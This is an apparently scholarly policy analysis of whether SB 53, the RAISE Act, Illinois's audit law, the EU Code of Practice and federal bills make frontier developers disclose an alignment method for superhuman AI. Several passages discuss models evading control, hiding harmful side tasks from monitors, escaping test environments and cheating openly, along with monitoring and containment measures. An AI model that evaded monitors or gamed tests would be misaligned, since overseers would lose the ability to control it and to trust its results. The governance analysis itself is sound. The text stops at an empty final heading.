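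Developer A could publish all of these entries word for word, and its silence about its alignment method would make none of them untrue.

### Frameworks that leave out evasion of control

On the opposing reading, there is a good argument that a framework breaks the law if it covers weapons and cyberattacks thoroughly but omits how the developer would keep a model from evading control. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and evasion of control is one way a catastrophic incident can happen. A document with no protocol for mitigating it lacks part of what the definition requires. The mitigations item also refers to catastrophic risks in general and does not suggest that developers may choose which ones to discuss.

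The law's purpose also supports this reading. In its findings, the legislature names loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and says that some developers do not report consistently and sufficiently enough to protect the public. The bill grew out of a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. In a passage the sponsors quote in their letter, the experts call for transparency about risks, mitigations and how the two relate. A reader who finds evasion of control among the risks should therefore be able to find out what the developer does about it.

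A developer might argue that its current models cannot evade control, so the risk is not "foreseeable and material". The developer would still have to describe the thresholds it used to reach that conclusion. It would be strange to publish a threshold for evading control without saying what happens when a model crosses it.

The opposing reading is probably right about a framework that does not address evasion of control. But it does not show that Developer B falls short, since Developer B's entry commits it to isolation, limited access to tools, a reviewing model and a way to shut the system down. These are mitigations for evasion of control in any ordinary sense of the word. They may even be better than alignment training when monitors can reliably catch a model's attempts to evade control, because staff can test them directly.

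SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it applies its mitigations and how it reviews whether they are adequate, and B has done both. A supporter of the opposing reading could also argue that monitoring does not "address" the risk from a model much more capable than its monitors, and that only alignment would. This may well be true as a matter of engineering, but SB 53 does not require a developer's mitigations to work.

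### The wording that California dropped

SB 53 would once have required much fuller disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (July 2025), a developer would have had to describe "in specific detail" its mitigations for catastrophic risk, and how it assesses their effectiveness. Its transparency report would have included the steps it took to address any risks it identified and the results of any tests of its mitigations. If releasing a model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for releasing it and any limitations in the assessments behind that decision.

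Developer B's entry would have been different under that version. The phrase "the mitigations that a large developer takes" suggests all of them, so B could hardly have left out RLHF if it relied on RLHF to make a model less likely to evade control. B would also have had to explain how it knew the training worked, which might have exposed the problem Wen and colleagues found, that people accept more wrong answers after RLHF. The entry still would not have exposed the lack of a method for superhuman systems, because the duty covered the mitigations a developer takes, not those it might need later.

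CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators replaced "describes in specific detail" with "describes how the large frontier developer approaches". The Assembly committee's September analysis lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030. Because they replaced wording that required a detailed account of every mitigation, it is hard to argue that "approaches" still requires one.

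One line in the Senate analysis supports the opposing reading by stating that developers must document their mitigation steps when a model exceeds a threshold. However, the enacted law has no such sentence, and the line closely matches an amendment that the Assembly committee proposed in July. Other parts of the Senate analysis are also out of date. For example, the sponsors' letter cites a paragraph of the bill about how developers justify their safety decisions, but the paragraph with that number in the enacted law lets developers publish a transparency report inside a longer document.

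The same caution applies to Bauer-Kahan's remark and the sponsors' letter, since both described a stricter bill than the one that passed. If developers could define their own protocols under that bill, they have at least as much freedom to do so under the final law.

### New York's amended law, clause by clause

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the Californian text closely. The main differences on frameworks and transparency reports are in the description that developers have to give and in the power to add to it later:

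| Clause | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Topics | Ten, including thresholds, mitigations, adequacy and third parties | The same ten, in almost identical words |
| Definition of a framework | Protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks | The same |
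| Definition of catastrophic risk | Three kinds of incident, including evasion of control, with minimum levels of harm | The same |
| Transparency report | Four summaries from large developers | The same four |
| Going beyond the minimum | The law encourages developers to match or exceed best practice in transparency reports | No such clause |
| Changing the duties | A state department recommends updates to three definitions | A new state office can make rules and consider further publication requirements |

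The New York State Senate's copy of the enacted RAISE Act includes the words "in detail" and "handles", but lawyers may not give them much weight. The law firm Wiley tells clients in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the framework clause uses the same language as California's. This is true of most of the clause, and many companies will probably publish one framework for both states.

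The differences in wording should still matter. A developer can describe its approach to a problem in general terms, but describing how it handles the problem seems to require saying what its staff do. "In detail" is also close to the wording that California removed two months after its committee analysed it. A New York court could reasonably conclude that the legislature wanted more than California requires, especially since it copied nearly all the rest of California's law.

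To be safe in New York, Developer B might add to its Californian entry:

> The second model reviews every action that changes a file, runs code or contacts another computer. Staff examine each flagged action within an hour, and suspend the model that took it if they cannot explain what that model was doing. We also train our models on human ratings, which reward them for following instructions and accepting correction.

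B needs something like the first two sentences, because "a second model reviews its actions" is not a detailed description. It is less clear whether B needs the third. If B counts on RLHF to make its models less inclined to evade control, a detailed account of its mitigations would be incomplete without that sentence. But if B maintains that it uses RLHF to make its products useful and relies on other measures for safety, it could leave the sentence out.

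The fuller entry would name an alignment method, but not one for superhuman systems, and Developer A could publish the same three sentences. Because "handles" is in the present tense, it is also hard to read the clause as covering a method that A has not yet used. It is not clear that B would have to explain where RLHF stops working, either. An attorney general could argue that a detailed description includes known weaknesses, but New York's law does not expressly require developers to state the limitations of each mitigation, as the EU Code does.

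New York could settle such questions by regulation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, under a clause that appears in full in the New York State Senate's copy of the matching Assembly bill. The office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would further safety and transparency. It might, for instance, define "in detail" to include every measure that a developer relies on to prevent evasion of control, with the evidence for each. California's law gives no agency a comparable power over the content of frameworks.

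### What New York's June 2025 bill required

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a standard for the mitigations themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol in place before deploying a model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures that, if successfully implemented would appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

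That bill required developers to describe in detail how they tested whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user in a way that made critical harm more likely. It did not treat evasion of control as a separate route to critical harm. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The bill also required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk.

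The March 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's list. On mitigations, it removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards, the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the requirement that the protections in the document be reasonable and capable of reducing the risk. A developer now has to describe how it applies mitigations and reviews their adequacy, and then follow that description. It no longer has to publish its safety plan before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

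Developer B could have complied with the June bill for a model that its monitors could catch by describing isolation and monitoring and arguing that they appropriately reduced the risk. For a model that could defeat the monitors, B might still have met the protocol requirement. The protections only had to reduce the risk "if successfully implemented", so B could perhaps have written that it would supervise the model through scalable oversight, which would reduce the risk if it succeeded. The other two duties would have been harder to avoid, because B would have needed safeguards that were in fact appropriate and could not have deployed the model without them.

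The June bill would therefore have put more pressure on B to find a method or stop, although it never required developers to name one. It would also have covered some companies that the final law does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold. Under the June bill, a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models was a large developer even if it had sold nothing.

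### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) starts the audits in 2028 and lets the auditor read unredacted documents, but it still only requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten topics, so an auditor could pass Developer B's Californian entry.

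## Whether the law should require developers to name an alignment method

A law could require developers to say whether they have an alignment method for superhuman systems without requiring them to have one. The usual reasons for keeping the government out of the choice of method, such as the immaturity of the science, are strong objections to a law that prescribes a method but much weaker objections to one that makes developers disclose what they have. Companies may respond to a disclosure requirement with statements generic enough to fit any company. The main proposals in California and Congress would not create such a requirement, though some would give officials enough power to add one.

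### Disclosing a method and using one

Suppose a legislature added this to the topics that a framework has to cover:

> The developer shall state whether it has a method for aligning models whose outputs its staff cannot evaluate. If it has one, it shall name the method, explain why the method should work on such models, and summarise the supporting evidence and the method's known limits. In either case, it shall say what it will do if no method is ready when it needs one.

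Developer B could comply in an afternoon by writing that it has no method and either briefly describing its plans or stating that it has no plans. It could then continue training models exactly as before.

A duty to use an alignment method would be far heavier than a duty to name one. Officials would have to decide which methods qualify and how well each must work, and B would have to adopt one of them or stop building more capable models. Most published arguments against prescriptive AI rules are about this heavier kind of duty.

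### The case for leaving the method to developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and says that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. It therefore recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later rules to draw on. It takes no position on any particular bill.

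In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case after a year of rapid progress in AI. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. In their account, SB 53 addresses this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management, because the companies have much of the technical expertise. The companies then disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies verify it. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so they are not independent support for this approach.

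A law that names an alignment method could entrench a weak one. A legislature that chose a method in 2022 would probably have chosen RLHF, then the leading technique, and would have locked in the weakness that Wen and colleagues measured two years later. A legislature choosing today might prefer nested oversight, and would then have to decide how to handle the kinds of task on which it usually fails. A developer that found a better method would have to run the required one alongside it or wait for an amendment.

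The EU Code reflects a similar concern. In recital (f), signatories recognise that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". The recital also encourages developers to advance the state of the art, and says that alternative approaches deserve recognition if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A fixed list of approved alignment methods would fit badly with these aims.

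Officials may also be the wrong people to draw up such a list. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his early 2026 Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, doubts that policymakers could design an effective standard for frontier safety, security or the testing of AI systems built by other AI systems, and thinks an attempt would probably make developers' practices worse. More advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so a standard written now could soon be out of date. Ball considers it partly a strength that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the choice of safeguards to the companies, a feature critics complain about.

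Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would have to follow any such standard. In the essay, however, Ball argues that independent organisations should check whether developers do what they say, and considers the lack of such checks a bigger flaw in the two state laws than their lack of prescribed safeguards.

### How much of this applies to disclosure

A supporter of the disclosure duty can accept nearly all of these arguments. A developer could comply by writing "none", so the duty would not entrench any method. Officials can ask a company which method it is relying on without knowing whether debate works better than interpretability. If the science is unsettled, it is useful to learn how unsettled the companies think it is.

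The case for generating evidence also supports requiring developers to name an alignment method. Legislators deciding in 2028 whether to restrict the training of superhuman systems would want to know how many developers had a method in 2026 and 2027, what the methods were, and whether the evidence for them had improved. It would be important to know if every developer had answered "none" in both years, and the existing rules would not reliably reveal that. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency should begin with requirements to publish information, "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". They also use the early history of the internet to show that design choices can persist for decades, and conclude that safety should be part of those choices from the start. That history is a reason to avoid a hasty mandate, but it is also a reason to ask developers about their methods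 early.

One objection opponents still raise to disclosure itself is that a duty to disclose an alignment method could become a duty to have one. Companies would not want to answer "none" in a public filing while a competitor names an impressive-sounding method. They might adopt whichever method sounds most convincing, and a developer that reported honest doubts about its research would look worse than one that had no doubts. The law could reduce this pressure by attaching no penalty to "none", but journalists and customers could still draw their own conclusions. However, disclosure is meant to inform those conclusions, and a company embarrassed by its answer has a reason to fund alignment research.

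Another objection is that the question gives alignment too much weight. A company might believe it is safest never to rely on a system's aims, and so focus on isolation, monitoring and slow deployment. It would have to write "none" under alignment, and careless readers would rate it lower for that. The objection is fair if the form asks only for a method. If the form also asks what the developer will do when no method is ready, the company can explain its approach there, and its answer might be better than a rival's half-tested method.

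Companies would also worry that naming a method would commit them to it. The state laws hold large developers to their own frameworks, so a developer that named debate as its method in January might fear that dropping it in June would break the law. Legislators could avoid this by treating the disclosure as a report on the current state of research. Developers would have to correct the report when that changed, but would be free to drop the method.

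American constitutional law poses a more awkward problem, because courts limit the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, considers what would happen if a court struck down that bill's transparency sections. A requirement to say whether a developer has a method would be easier to defend, because the answer is closer to fact than opinion. A company could challenge a requirement to explain why the method should work on systems nobody has built, because that explanation is largely opinion. The EU would not face this obstacle.

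### The case for a compulsory answer

Few people have proposed requiring developers to name an alignment method, but several have argued for something close to it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the nearest attempt to get the information without a law. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, collects evidence from public documents and a survey of companies. A panel of independent experts then uses the evidence to grade the companies in six areas. One area, existential safety, includes companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D in that area, although the best overall grade was a C+.

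These grades are expert judgements, and the institute has a stake in the debate. They are still a sign that companies had not convinced informed readers. But a D could mean that a company has no plan, a poor plan, or a good plan it has not published. If Developer A kept its method secret, the panel would have no basis for grading it above Developer B. The panel could tell them apart only if developers were required to name their methods.

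Some advocates want to go well beyond disclosure. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and many other groups argue that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding standards (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set those standards, and they want models independently evaluated before companies deploy them, even internally. They complain that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The signatories do not ask for an alignment method, but they would have trouble defending a standard for controlling advanced AI that did not require developers to say how they meant to control it.

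OpenAI has accepted part of the principle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, companies would evaluate their models for risks including loss of control and misalignment, put safeguards in place, and "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed". SB 53's ten topics do not mention misalignment, so the proposal comes closer to requiring developers to name an alignment method. However, a company could still explain that it manages misalignment by monitoring its models, as Developer B would.

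There is also an argument for acting quickly. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, visibility is more useful now than it will be next year because today's misaligned models are "loud", meaning they cheat openly and do not seem to avoid detection. Training against the misbehaviour testers find will mostly leave the kind they miss, and the EU Code gives this as its example of a limitation. If that is right, readers need to know a company's method to judge how far to trust its clean test results.

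Opponents of the requirement can reply that this is an argument for reporting what models do, since incident reports and test results describe existing systems, while a statement about aligning superhuman systems describes a hope. They might add that officials with limited time should read about a model's escape from a test environment last month before they read a research plan. That order is sensible, but the statement would take up perhaps two pages a year per company, so it would take little attention away from incident reports.

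### Safety cases

The law could require developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and railways write them, and some AI researchers want developers to do the same before training or releasing dangerous models. This would require more than disclosure, but the law would not have to prescribe a method, because the developer chooses the argument and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

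Whether a safety case would reveal the difference between A and B depends on which argument they need. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that people can rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The first two arguments do not need an alignment method, and B could make both honestly about a model whose misbehaviour its monitors can reliably catch. The third does need one, so once a model became too capable for the first two, A could submit its method but B would have nothing to submit.

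This would be a strong rule if regulators could judge the arguments. But it would expose B's problem late, when B had already spent a great deal on the model and had a strong incentive to stretch the argument from control a little further. A disclosure duty would reveal the problem years earlier but would not stop B from going ahead. The two would work well together, because regulators who had read several years of disclosures would know which companies were likely to have no argument to offer.

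Khan's analysis shows why a mandatory safety case would be hard to run today. There are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, so a regulator would have no agreed standard for judging the safety case. Ball's doubts about official expertise apply fully to such a requirement, but hardly at all to a duty under which officials collect and publish developers' answers.

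### Would companies answer in boilerplate?

The most direct objection to a disclosure duty is that nobody would learn anything from the answers. A company's lawyers could write, "We are pursuing a portfolio of techniques, including scalable oversight and interpretability, and will strengthen our safeguards as capabilities advance." Every developer with a research department could sign this. It would satisfy a loosely worded duty to describe an approach to alignment, while hiding the difference between A and B as well as the existing filings do. It might even do harm, because the company could later cite it as proof that it had dealt with alignment.

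The risk of legal action makes this worse. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes how the Midas Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own safety policy. The accusation came within a day of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Ball takes no side, but points out that such policies are bound to contain ambiguities and that no trusted institution exists to resolve them. A company that watched this dispute could reasonably decide to make its own policy shorter and vaguer.

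How informative the answers are depends largely on how the law words the question. If it asks developers to "describe your approach to alignment", they can respond with generalities. The question "Do you have a method that you would rely on today for models whose outputs your staff cannot evaluate?" would require a yes or no first, followed by as much explanation as the company liked. If the law also penalised false answers, a careless "yes" would be risky.

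The rest of the answer needs set fields. Khan makes this point about transparency reports in general: they need a defined list of contents, with a stated level of detail, a schedule and a place to file them. Khan would also have developers give a regulator an unredacted copy, and have someone rule on disputed redactions. Otherwise the developer writes the report and decides what to leave out of it. Applied to alignment methods, a short form might come back like this, with invented answers:

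| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Method you would rely on today | Debate before trained human judges | None |
| Why it should work when staff cannot evaluate outputs | Judges only have to follow the disputed step, not the whole work | Not applicable |
| Hardest test so far | Hidden flaws in code that judges could not assess unaided | Not applicable |
| Result | Judges found 70% of the flaws | Not applicable |
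| Known limits | Fails when both debaters miss the flaw | Not applicable |
| If no method is ready | Will not train past the next capability threshold | No decision yet |

A company could not copy anything in either column from a competitor without lying. A's method misses three flaws in ten, so it is not ready to supervise anything dangerous. Outside researchers could ask how hard the flaws were to find and try to repeat the test. A might have to withhold some details as trade secrets, but it could name debate as its method without publishing its training code.

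B could still try to get around the form. It might write "RLHF with AI assistance", claim that this should work on superhuman systems, and cite a few internal tests. An official could not prove that this is not a method, because there is no agreed definition of one. The form cannot force B to be candid, but B would break the law if it said nothing. It would have to put a specific claim in writing beside its hardest test, and a reader could see that the test involved essays that the raters understood perfectly well.

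Ball warns that independent verification could turn into box-checking, and the same could happen here if officials checked only that each field was filled in. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that any serious regime has to confirm both that standards are effective and that developers follow them. An auditor could at least confirm that A's debate experiments took place and gave the reported result. No auditor can yet settle the scientific question of whether those experiments show that debate will work on a much more capable system.

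### The proposals in California and Congress

On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts under an executive order from September. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for AI developers. Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and could order a shutdown in an emergency.

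Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The article also quotes approval from the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, and from Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI. Bullock describes the report as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's office describes a power to cap it, which the state might not use.

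Three federal proposals were in play by early December, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do it:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it, combined risk-management frameworks with independent audits and incident reports.
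- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the evaluating.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government-set standards. Its sponsors also want mandatory safety frameworks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

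None of these descriptions includes a duty to name an alignment method or admit to having none. Against the four questions, the proposals come out as follows:

| Proposal | Name a method? | Explain why it should hold? | Give evidence and limits? | Commit to a course if it is not ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California recommendations | No, unless the state's standards add it | The same | Independent tests of models, not of methods for later ones | Partly: containment and shutdown protocols |
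| FRONTIER | No, but rules on frameworks might add it | The same | Audits and risk assessments | No, though the government could block a model |
| MONITOR | No | Only if the licensing body asks | Independent evaluation before approval | No, though an unapproved model could not go on sale |
| SAFE AI | No, unless government standards add it | The same | Government tests before internal or external use | Partly: limits on growth and required human oversight |

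The proposals are strongest on the fourth question, but mostly because they let the government stop a developer, which is different from the developer saying in advance what it will do. Under MONITOR, B could keep its plans private until it applied for a licence.

Under some of these schemes, officials could add the missing question about alignment methods without a new statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would also have let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps such a power, officials could add the question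 in one line of a rule. This would not conflict with the bill's policy of not setting safety standards, because a developer could comply by answering "none".

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making the question unavoidable. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating frontier AI, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Suppose B's models design most of its training experiments, and a manager approves each one after reading a summary that a model wrote. To decide whether that oversight is meaningful, CAISI would need to ask how B's staff can tell a good experiment from one that only looks good, which is a practical form of the alignment problem. B could avoid the problem by limiting its models to research that its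 staff can still check. That would improve safety but would not show whether B has a method for overseeing research beyond that limit. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

Hashim and colleagues read the oversight clause as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, and California's cap on recursive self-improvement could have a similar effect. Either limit would matter most to a company that plans to have AI systems do the alignment research for superhuman systems. Depending on where officials set the limit, they could stop a dangerous feedback loop, the only work the company was counting on to make its next system safe, or both. Officials would need to know which companies have such a plan before deciding, but neither proposal, as its backers describe it, requires companies to disclose this.

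## Whether the rules reach AI systems that do not exist yet

The EU Code requires developers to plan for models they have not built, but only up to the next risk tier, which each developer defines for itself. The two state laws do not require developers to describe mitigations for future models, but they cover models that a company uses internally before release. This matters because a company may use its most capable system for its own research long before selling it. Developer B could comply with all these rules without revealing that it has no alignment method for superhuman systems, although under the Code this might get harder as B came closer to needing one.

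### What the Code requires about future models

A systemic risk tier is a level of risk that a developer defines and then uses to decide which mitigations a model needs. For some risks the Code lets developers use other criteria, but for loss of control they have to define tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a developer may add other factors, such as the model's propensities. Samwald and colleagues attach several duties about future models to these tiers or set them alongside:

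| Measure | What the developer has to do | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Define at least one tier that its model has not reached | To the next tier |
| 1.1(2)(b) | Describe at a high level the mitigations it would need at each tier | To the highest tier it has defined |
| 1.1(2)(c) | Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far | To the next tier |
| 1.3 | Assess whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop and use its models | 12 months |
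| 7.3(4) | Describe how it plans to develop the model further, how more advanced models may differ, and any new mitigations it intends to use for them | Six months for development techniques, no stated period for the rest |

The estimate in Measure 1.1(2)(c) can be a range or a probability distribution, and developers can base it on surveys or forecasts they make together. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Developer B might write that it expects to pass the next tier between March and December 2027, assuming its computing power keeps growing at the current rate.

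Measure 1.3 requires developers to review their framework every year, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it will become inadequate, for example because they are about to change how they build models. The Code does not require them to give the AI Office the assessment itself.

Measure 7.3(4) includes development "through the use of other AI models". A company that planned to have AI systems improve its model over the next six months would therefore have to say so in its Model Report.

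### The developer decides where the next tier lies

The Code does not specify how far each new tier should be above the last. Suppose Developer B's best model can work on software by itself for a day. B could set its next tier at a week. Staff might still be able to check a week of the model's work, so B could describe adequate mitigations for that tier without including an alignment method for superhuman systems. Once a model reached that tier, B would have to define another, which it could set at a month. B could continue like this for years without defining a tier at which people can no longer judge the work.

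The AI Office would have some grounds to object. The tiers have to be "appropriate", and B has to justify how using them keeps the risk acceptable. If B's next model were likely to pass the new tier before B could prepare the mitigations, the tier would be too close to be useful. One of the Code's recitals also calls for signatories to extrapolate from research trends when they identify risks. But none of these provisions sets a minimum distance between tiers.

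Researchers can measure a superhuman tier by planting flaws in the model's work and counting how many the reviewers find. A tier could start at the point where reviewers with AI assistance miss more than half of the planted flaws. This answers another objection B might raise, that nobody could measure such a tier because people cannot grade work they do not understand.

Small steps are riskier if models improve in jumps. A new model might skip the one-week tier and be able to work alone for three months, a level for which B had described no mitigations. The Code would then require B to hold the model back until B found mitigations.

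### How the two developers would describe their next tiers

Suppose both developers have reached Tier 2 for loss of control. They define Tier 3 as the point where a model can hide a harmful side task from their current monitors in at least 5% of tests. Both could write:

> Once a model reaches Tier 3, we would run it in an isolated environment, add a second independent monitor and limit each task to one hour. Staff would approve any action that affects other systems.

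This is a reasonable high-level description. Developer A does not need its method at Tier 3, because its staff can still judge the actions they approve. Developers A and B can therefore submit identical entries.

Now suppose both add a Tier 4, where reviewers with AI assistance miss more than half of the planted flaws. Staff approval is worth much less here, because staff may approve an action without seeing what is wrong with it. Developer A could write that it would train the model through debate and use it only after the method had passed a stated test. Developer B has several options:

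- It could restrict the model to work that a computer can check, such as formal mathematical proofs, and keep it isolated from everything else.
- It could promise not to develop or use a Tier 4 model.
- It could write that it would need an alignment method, "to be developed".

B could honestly adopt either of the first two, and so could a cautious company that had a method. The two companies would have a real reason to write different entries only if both intend to use Tier 4 models for work that nobody can check and both accept that isolation and monitoring would not be enough.

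Even then, B could satisfy the wording without having a method. Measure 1.1(2)(b) covers the mitigations that a developer "would need to implement", whether or not it has them. Both companies could truthfully write that they would need "a training method that works when reviewers cannot judge the outputs". The general duty to describe "implemented and planned" measures reveals more. If A had decided to use debate at Tier 4, it would have to list debate as a planned measure, while B would have no method to list. If A had not yet decided, it could leave debate out.

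Is "to be developed" an acceptable entry? The Code does not say that mitigations for an unreached tier must already exist, and "would need" suggests that they may not. But the phrase alone probably falls short, because it does not describe a mitigation and does not help B justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. B could fix both problems by being candid:

> We would need a way to train models whose work our reviewers cannot judge, and we do not have one. We will not develop a model past Tier 4 until we have a method that passes the test in Annex C.

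This entry very likely complies, and it gives the AI Office the information it would want. A vaguer entry, such as "enhanced oversight techniques, currently under development", is harder to assess because it could describe a method that has passed its first tests or a research team with no staff yet. The Office might accept it for a tier that B expects to reach in five years but not for one that B expects to reach in nine months.

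B's other filings also become more revealing as the date approaches. The 12-month assessment would cover the period in which B expected to pass Tier 4, so B would have to consider whether a framework with a missing mitigation was still appropriate. In its Model Report, B would have to describe "any" new mitigations it intended to use for more advanced models. If it had none, it could leave the entry blank, but an official who compared the blank with B's nine-month estimate would have reason to ask about the missing mitigation. This is the closest the Code comes to exposing the gap, and it works only if B has defined a tier at that level.

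### What six months covers when progress doubles

How much a six-month plan covers depends on how fast models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

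On the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

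Converting METR's range into progress at the earlier pace gives:

| Speed compared with the earlier rate | Progress in six months | Progress in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | About 8 months' worth | About 16 months' worth |
| 2 times | 12 months' worth | 24 months' worth |
| 3 times | 18 months' worth | 36 months' worth |

Faster progress makes the Code's fixed periods more useful in one respect. If a superhuman system was two years away at the earlier pace, it would be one year away at double that pace, and a six-month plan would cover half the remaining time instead of a quarter. But the AI Office would still have only six months to act on the plan. If B needed a year to develop and test an alignment method but first reported the problem six months ahead, the report would come too late.

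Progress may also speed up further within the six months. Bot Mutiny reports METR's rough guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from this that AI must be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their labour is only one input to better models, alongside computing power for training and experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, very roughly estimates a factor of ten.

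Better models could then speed up the researchers even more. But new ideas get harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. These are extrapolations from one company's recent record, so they are weak evidence about dates. They are still a good reason to require any developer that treats Tier 4 as a distant problem to explain why.

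The schedule for updating Model Reports leaves another gap. Signatories normally have to update the report on their most capable released models every six months, which would also renew the plan for the next six months, but they don't have to if the model has not changed. If B made no changes to its public model and worked only on an internal successor, its last published plan could expire without a replacement. B would have to update the report only if something materially undermined its case that the public model was safe.

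### Future models under the state laws

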